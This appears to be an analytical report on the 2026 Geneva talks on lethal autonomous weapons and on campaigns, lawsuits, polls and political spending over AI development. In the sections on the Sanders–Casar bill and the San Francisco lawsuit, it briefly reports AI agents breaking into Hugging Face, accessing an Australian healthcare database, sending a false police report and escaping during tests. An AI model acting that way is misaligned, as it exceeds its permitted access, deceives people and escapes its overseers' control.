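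Human Rights Watch blamed the last changes to the text on certain states, including Russia and the United States. These changes removed the wording on ethics, design, development, predictability and traceability. They also removed references to international law in general and kept only the law of armed conflict, which leaves out human rights law, the law that governs the police. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought some of the most fundamental changes at the last minute.

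The removal of the terms "predictability" and "traceability" may matter most in practice. The ICRC had wanted to keep them because they helped turn the general ban on indiscriminate attacks into something engineers could test. The requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects remains, and it partly overlaps with the removed terms. But a commander can claim to understand a drone without being able to show how often it fails or why it selected a particular truck.

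Governments interpret even the agreed words differently. Türkiye accepted the report only after declaring that each "must" in it reflects duties a state already has. In its view, the references to human control create no new standard, and the text should not become a step towards a binding treaty. France and Portugal, which were much more favourable to the draft, urged others to be flexible because it was not a treaty. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the same governments would accept the same words as law.

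### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference, a meeting of all the CCW's parties held about every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. It had to decide what to do with the experts' text.

On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed that negotiators meet three times in 2027, for 25 days in all, and present a draft protocol at the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. That was almost as much meeting time as the experts had used in three years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then led the push at the conference.

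| Governments | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| The seven above | A binding treaty, negotiated within a year |
| China and Ukraine | Open to a new protocol |
| France | A "hybrid document", part binding and part not |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye | No commitment to binding rules |
| United States | Five more years of talks, on optional guidelines |
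| Russia | More discussion, with no new restrictions |

A month earlier, France and Germany had joined the Irish-led call for a negotiating mandate. Their positions in November suggest that some of the 50 that joined supported negotiations more firmly than a binding result.

Russia first fought over procedure. On the opening day it blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had signalled this at the preparatory meeting in September, when its delegate said that observers should speak only on subjects they specialise in and should not accuse member states, according to a United Nations transcript. In November Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, so the others continued informally to get around its veto. On the final day, the delegation from Egypt, which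 has signed the convention but never ratified it, shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-member countries.

Russia still held that existing law is enough, and told the September meeting that states should choose their own methods of human control. The United States also opposed a binding text. But diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans were seeking wording everyone could accept while Russia was filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

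The conference reached a decision before dawn on Saturday 21 November, after overnight talks. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the final hours. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Brazilian diplomat who explained that they were afraid of going home with nothing. This is a predictable effect of deciding by consensus, because a government that wants no new rules minds failure very little and can hold out longer than the others.

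### What the new mandate decides

The members agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under the law of armed conflict. According to Stanciuc, the experts have until 2028 to deliver their report, and the rules they propose could be binding or optional.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. Her view has some merit, because the old mandate was for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. Diplomats also use the word "elaborate" when they mean a treaty. In 2019, for example, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later.

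Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law, said it postponed the problem for two years. Max Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking about the weapons for a 14th year. Austria had warned in September that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the remaining disputes.

The campaigners have the stronger argument, because governments want different things and two more years of drafting may not change that. The experts could spend 2027 improving the sections on testing and human control and still find in 2028 that Russia rejects a binding text. Bonnie Docherty, an arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, told The Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. At that pace, if they began only after a report in November 2028, they would finish in early 2030, and countries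 would then have to ratify the treaty.

The mandate also leaves the main contents open. Governments have yet to decide whether to ban weapons that target people, whether to restore the limit on targets, or how to check compliance. Pressing for these additions could make a binding agreement harder to reach, but a treaty without them could change little.

### What the veto protects

Consensus among 128 countries is a demanding test. If each had a 99% chance of accepting a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be

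0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

Stop Killer Robots counts about a dozen countries that oppose a binding treaty, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). A lone objector may give way under pressure from other countries, but that pressure may be less effective against a group of opponents.

A CCW protocol binds only the countries that choose to join it, so Russia could let the others write one and then refuse to ratify it. The usual defence of a veto, that no country should have to accept law it did not agree to, is therefore weak here. Russia's veto mainly prevents the others from making rules among themselves in this forum.

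A better defence is that consensus keeps the major military powers in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW. Britain told the September meeting that the convention was "uniquely suited" to the subject and stressed delegations' legal, military and technical expertise. Rules that such countries helped to write may also be easier for their armies to follow.

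The CCW's recent record makes it harder to believe that the Geneva talks can produce a treaty. Its members last agreed a new protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. In 2025 they struggled to find a country willing to chair their annual meeting, which was meant to last three days but shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) describes this as part of a deliberate effort to undermine the convention.

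### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has been far more favourable. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025. In November 2025 the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, supported another resolution by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia.

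These majorities do not all support a treaty. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation", Stop Killer Robots reports. A government could support that and still want a voluntary result. The campaign counts 130 states that favour a binding treaty, but only 76 had said by September that they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Those 76 are probably the best guide to which states would take part if negotiations began soon.

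### Three routes to a treaty

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, expected governments to choose at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing talks. They chose to extend them, but the November decision does not stop a group of states from starting separate talks.

| Route | Who can block it | Likely members | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Any party | Possibly most major military powers | Weak, or voluntary |
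| General Assembly conference | A majority, or fewer if the conference adopts stricter rules | Many states, few major powers | Moderate to strong |
| Treaty among willing states | Nobody outside the group | States that already want limits | Strong |

Supporters have one way to force negotiations within the CCW. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must call a conference open to all states. The convention has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and 70 already say they are ready to negotiate. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the way states adopted the original convention in 1980, by consensus. Supporters could therefore start negotiations over Russia's objection, but they probably could not get a protocol adopted.

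Supporters of a treaty could take the issue to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly cannot make binding law by passing a resolution, but it can call a conference to write a treaty or adopt a finished text for countries to sign. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained. Russia has never joined the treaty, but China did seven years later.

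Russia has used this route too. In 2019 it sponsored the resolution that began work on the cybercrime convention. The resolution passed by only 79 votes to 60, with the United States and most of Europe opposed. Russia can still argue that weapons belong in a specialised forum, but it can hardly object in principle to starting work on a treaty without consensus.

The closest precedent for negotiating a treaty among willing states is the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006, CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo the following February, and 107 states adopted a treaty in May 2008, after the 15 months that Docherty mentions. As with the landmine treaty, the United States, Russia and China did not join.

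Autonomous weapons would be harder to deal with this way. Most governments can recognize a cluster bomb, but an autonomous drone may look identical to a piloted one. The countries that began the Oslo talks also had a simple aim, while today's supporters want to ban some weapons and regulate others. They already have a draft, though, and outside the CCW they could restore whatever Russia and the United States removed.

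### Many members or strong rules

A treaty's value depends on both what it forbids and who joins. A strict treaty that covered a fifth of the world's autonomous weapons and prevented half of their unlawful strikes would prevent 10% of the total. A weak treaty that covered every weapon would do as well if it prevented one unlawful strike in ten.

A weak treaty that only repeats existing duties probably would not achieve even that. Armies that already ignore the rule of distinction are unlikely to start obeying it just because a second treaty includes it. A weak treaty could also do harm, since an army might defend a careless practice by pointing out that negotiators had considered a ban and dropped it. In 2011 about 50 states rejected a CCW protocol that would have allowed some of the cluster munitions the 2008 treaty banned, partly because they did not want a lower standard to compete with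 the higher one.

A strict treaty can affect countries that never join. The United States never joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, but its last manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, after years of pressure on investors and falling orders. Governments will still accept criticism over a weapon they consider useful enough. The United States sent cluster munitions from its stockpiles to Ukraine in 2023, and both sides have used them in the war.

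A treaty on autonomous weapons depends largely on a few uncommitted countries. If China, Ukraine and most of NATO joined, it would cover a large share of the drones that armies are building, even without Russia and the United States. These countries have been willing to discuss a protocol in Geneva, but they risked little by doing so while Russia was sure to block it, so nobody yet knows whether they would sign. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that treating anything short of a ban as a failure can hide the points on which states already agree. One such point might be a rule that a person must always be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, which the experts have accepted but not made law.

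The CCW could well produce a detailed but voluntary text by 2028. It is very unlikely to produce a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people unless Russia, and probably also the United States, changes position. Supporters of a ban who wait until 2028 and then turn to another forum will have lost two years.

States that want a treaty do not have to choose between Geneva and another forum yet. They could keep negotiating in Geneva while asking the General Assembly to prepare a conference that would begin if the CCW had no draft of a binding protocol by the end of 2027. The threat of a conference would give them leverage they lacked in the early hours of 21 November. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, so it might make some concessions to keep the talks where it has a veto.

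## Petitions, lobbying and lawsuits, and whether they change law

Campaigners have no vote in Geneva, Congress or Parliament, so they have to persuade people who do, or find a judge willing to act first. A demand becomes law in stages: a legislator takes it up, someone writes it into a bill, a majority passes the bill, and officials enforce it. The campaign over AI development has got as far as a bill several times. It has come closest to winning a majority in a series of local votes on data centres, where most voters were worried about things other than AI development.

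### Names, numbers and procedures

A statement by prominent people relies on the signatories' reputations. A legislator with no technical training has a reason to listen when Geoffrey Hinton warns about AI, however many other people sign. The number of signatures matters more for a mass petition, because each signatory might also be a voter. A formal petition starts an official procedure. For example, the British government responds to a petition on Parliament's website once it has 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers it for debate at 100,000.

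Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* used this procedure to ask Britain to pursue a worldwide agreement. Amendment's *Pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is an informal online petition that goes to candidates for American public office.

| Appeal | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Open letter on AI weapons (2015) | 34,378 |
| Pause letter (2023) | 31,810 |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | 71,390 |
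| Amendment petition for the Sanders–Casar bill | 833 in October 2026 |
| UK Parliament petition for a global ban | 63 in June 2026, about three months before it closed |

The signature totals reflect publicity more than opinion. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts ControlAI's mailing list at more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. If one in five of those roughly 50,000 British subscribers had signed Woolley's petition, the government would have had to respond.

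*Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2017) tracked the hourly growth of all 20,000 petitions on an earlier UK government site. More than 99% failed to reach 10,000 signatures, and only 0.1%, or about 20 petitions, reached 100,000. A petition's ability to attract new signatories usually fell sharply within hours.

Even a huge petition may change nothing. In 2019 more than 6 million people signed a petition to cancel Brexit. MPs debated it, but the government refused. In 2020 more than a million signed the footballer Marcus Rashford's petition for free school meals during the holidays, and the government largely gave in within weeks. But councils, businesses and opposition MPs were pressing for the same thing, so nobody can say how much the signatures contributed.

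Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, which separates the effect of the calls from other causes. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. An effect of that size can decide a close vote, but only if the bill gets a vote. An AI petition would probably have less effect, because signing online takes less effort than calling and no rich industry was fighting the anti-bullying bill.

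### From open letter to bill

Senator Sanders's data-centre moratorium bill shows how an open letter can enter legislation. The U.S. Senate text begins with findings, which give the reasons for a law but impose no requirements. They list sixteen statements or actions by individuals and groups. Two are the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement, both quoted at length, and most of the others are remarks by technology executives.

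The drafters seem to have cared more about who signed than how many did. They described the pause letter, which had over 30,000 signatures, as the work of more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers, and named only three people. They credited the Statement to Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders".

The bill's drafters used the letters' warnings but not their remedies. The pause letter called for a halt to training, while the bill, which has not passed, would halt construction.

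The later Sanders–Casar bill is much closer to the Statement, since both would prohibit superintelligence. It came eleven months after the Statement and two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which Sanders gave as a reason for acting. The idea may have come from the Statement, but it seems unlikely that the signatures alone would have produced the bill.

### ControlAI's briefings

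ControlAI's staff meet legislators one at a time, explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and ask them to support a statement in public. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers* describes the aim as building common knowledge. An MP who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of sounding foolish, and a public list of colleagues with the same worry makes it safer to speak.

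By 5 May 2026, more than 160 meetings had helped the campaign gain 125 British signatories, lgonza reports. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of MPs had signed. The rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

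lgonza ranks this among the fastest such campaigns in recent British politics. The post's authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they acknowledge, and they chose the eight campaigns for comparison. The most similar is Zero Hour, which won the support of 246 MPs and peers for a climate bill in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 signatories in 16 months come to 94 a year. But if only Westminster counts, the figure is 70, and if the briefings began in September 2024, as *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers* says, it falls to 56. ControlAI was still faster, with about three staff members on the work.

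ControlAI's campaign also asked for less than Zero Hour's. Zero Hour's supporters endorsed a particular bill, whereas ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban. The September letter asking the prime minister to back Alex Sobel's ban had just over 70 signatories.

According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Andy Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Eleven weeks later Burnham announced that he would use the presidency to seek the Manchester Compact. The letter may have encouraged him, but he was already planning for the G20, and the compact contains no ban.

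ControlAI also helped draft an amendment that Sobel and other MPs proposed to a government cyber security bill in March 2026. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale harm to human life. The Commons had not considered the amendment by the time of lgonza's post. Amending a government bill was a promising approach because the government finds time for its own bills but rarely for bills like Sobel's.

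Outside Britain, the campaign is at an earlier stage. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, which helped bring about parliamentary hearings. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, MPs and senators from several parties have signed a statement calling for a "trust but verify" agreement to prohibit superintelligence. In the United States, with little more than one full-time employee, the campaign met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 congressional offices in a similar period. Neither effort appears to have produced a bill. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026.

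The companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is uneven, because MPs do not have to publish their meetings and ministers have good reasons to meet large employers. But ministers decide which bills get enough time to pass, and they turned down Sobel's bill.

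Friends of the Earth overcame a similar problem in the 2000s with a campaign called the Big Ask. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, signed a motion for a binding climate law. The government adopted the idea, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. ControlAI has the support of a much smaller share of MPs, and it also has to persuade ministers who hope that AI companies will invest in Britain.

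### Stop Killer Robots and its allies

The weapons campaign has mainly tried to persuade governments. Stop Killer Robots' member organisations lobby their own foreign ministries, while specialists in Geneva suggest wording, follow the talks and publish each country's position. A government that has publicly supported a treaty then finds it harder to withdraw that support quietly.

Before the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots' *Advocacy briefing* said states must "mandate negotiations on a legal instrument", but the states agreed only to write an instrument that might not be binding. The coalition has done better over a longer period. Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in 2020, and Stop Killer Robots now counts 130 in favour of a binding treaty.

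That comparison exaggerates the progress, because a treaty that bans some weapons and restricts others is easier to support than a complete ban. The coalition also had powerful allies in the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General, and the war in Ukraine made the subject harder to ignore. Still, governments were slow to take up the issue before the campaign began, and the first UN talks followed within about a year of its public launch. That sequence is better evidence of influence than the campaign over AI development has so far, although the main opponents have not changed their positions.

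### Protests by employees and in the street

Employees can put pressure on a company in a way that outside petitioners cannot, because the company needs their work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

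The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the work with other companies, and Palantir's version of Maven helped to choose targets in Iran in 2026. Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Like Anthropic's pledge to pause, the promise was a company policy and lasted only until the company chose to end it.

The threat to resign is also weaker when a company can easily replace people. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with Israel. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft employees had already protested for months. Their protests probably made the report more embarrassing, but they had not been enough on their own.

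PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises mostly small street protests for an international pause. In June 2025 about 60 people held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise to governments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a full safety report. Two months later 60 British legislators signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint. PauseAI won more support for this complaint than its size would suggest, probably because it could point to a particular promise and a missing document. The promise was voluntary, so there was no law to enforce.

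### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits tried to bypass legislators by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI had wanted something milder than the Sanders–Casar ban, but the freeze it now seeks is hardly milder, since it would cover new models at five of the largest developers.

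The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, such as those against public nuisances or hacking. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents from the previous few months. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

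Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

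To win a freeze, private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. The plaintiffs in this case say they had to divert resources from other work, and California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023. They must also show that the companies broke the law or acted unfairly. The break-ins are useful evidence of this, but the risk of extinction is harder to use because the harm has not happened.

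The third hurdle, the remedy, is probably the highest. If the problem is that agents escape during tests, a judge could order safer tests. An order to stop all new models would also stop harmless ones, and judges usually prefer to leave such large decisions to legislators. It would also bind only the five defendants, so other companies could continue.

A lawsuit can be useful even if it fails. If the judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which might help legislators write better rules. But lawsuits also give companies a reason to say less about danger, because a chief executive whose honest estimate of the risk appears in a complaint may not publish another.

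### What polls can show

Campaigners often cite polls to show that it would be politically safe for legislators to act. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who might accept superhuman AI if it met those conditions with people who want a permanent ban.

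Support can fall when a poll question mentions a drawback. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 79% of voters want companies to prove their systems are safe before release. In the same poll, 57% want more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two questions cover different policies, so the mention of slower progress may not explain the whole 22-point gap. But a pause would slow progress, so the 57% figure is a better guide to support for one.

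The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland used a more demanding method, in which respondents considered arguments on both sides before answering. They took seriously the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still supported five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties also favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. This is good evidence that people can still support regulation after considering arguments against it, at least when the regulation stops short of a ban on superintelligence.

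The programme's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 1,202 adult respondents, surveyed from 30 July to 7 August, and a margin of error of 3 points. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. Weighting can correct for the panel's age or income, but not for an unusual interest in politics, so the real uncertainty is larger than 3 points.

Advocates also overstate what polls show. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) asserts that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose the development and deployment of AI. But when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whom people would trust to read medical scans, 81% chose AI and a human together, 14% only a human and 3% only AI, so 84% would accept some use of AI. Many people seem to want AI to be supervised, which is a much weaker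 demand than opposing its development and deployment.

A poll also rarely shows how much people care. Suppose 64% of voters favour a ban, but only one in fifty of them would change their vote over it, which is 1.3% of the electorate. If 20% oppose the ban and one in ten of them would change their vote, that is 2% of the electorate, and a cautious politician would side with the minority.

### Votes on data centres

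In November 2026, American voters chose restrictions or bans on data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that Trapnell (2026) counted in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them altogether. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

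The Ohio bans are hard legal limits that voters passed, while some of the measures elsewhere were only advisory. The voters' motives were mostly local, and Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land. A company that cannot build in Piqua can look for a site in another town, so the bans may move computing power without reducing it.

*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after calling for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. The campaigns against data centres and superintelligence have begun to merge. *Congress*, a petition from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, supports the Sanders–Casar bill. Such an alliance could give the superintelligence campaign the voters it lacks, but many of them might lose interest if companies paid for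 their own power plants and cooled their chips without local water.

### The industry's money

AI companies and their investors can lobby legislators and also help elect them through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reported that these groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

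The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

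More than a quarter of the spending went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores did not give Leading the Future a nominee with a different position on regulation.

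Both networks then became cautious. According to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Their largest bet on such a race failed. Two groups, one of them part of Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Public First also had failures, including $857,426 spent on a losing House candidate in Florida. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

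The spending looks more successful in White's *Election results*, a tracker that combines money from AI and cryptocurrency groups. In the primaries for 88 seats, these groups got the result they wanted in 80. But a group can build such a record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Only 72% of the money was on the winning side, which suggests that the groups did worse in races where they spent more.

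The spending's main effect may also be to deter legislators, which election results don't measure. A legislator who saw a group spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill at all. The midterms probably weakened this deterrent, since accepting the money became an embarrassment in South Carolina. Democrats who want regulation have also won control of Congress, although President Trump could still veto a bill.

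### Vague demands, famous names and backlash

Critics complain that petitions are too vague to become law. The pause letter and the Statement both left their key terms undefined. Supporters can answer that a petition only has to show that people want something done, and legislators' staff can write the details, as they did for the Sanders–Casar bill. But a signature doesn't show support for those details, since someone can want a prohibition on superintelligence and still object to 20-year prison sentences. The Big Ask avoided this problem by asking for a particular kind of law from the start, so MPs who signed its motion knew roughly what they were supporting.

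Another complaint is that campaigns use famous people with no expertise to get attention. The Duke of Sussex, for example, knows no more about controlling AI than most people. Early lists of signatories to the pause letter also included people who had not signed, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But famous names get a subject into the news, and Rashford's campaign shows that a celebrity can help change policy when he has a specific request and personal experience of the problem. Sanders's staff cited Hinton and Bengio in their findings but left out the royals, so the celebrities may have helped with publicity without doing much to persuade legislators.

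The most serious charge against the campaigns is that they harden their opponents, but two possible examples are weak evidence of a backlash against the Statement. Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" in September 2026, the month Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, but he had opposed regulation long before then. Leading the Future began in August 2025, two months before the Statement. The surveys from 2025 also found support for regulation in both parties.

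That could change if voters come to see a ban as Bernie Sanders's idea. Steve Bannon signed the Statement, but the main bill based on the same demand has two left-wing sponsors. In Britain, ControlAI has tried to avoid being associated with one side by recruiting from every large party, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a sponsor from each party. A Republican co-sponsor would probably do more to protect the Sanders–Casar bill from a backlash than another 70,000 signatures.
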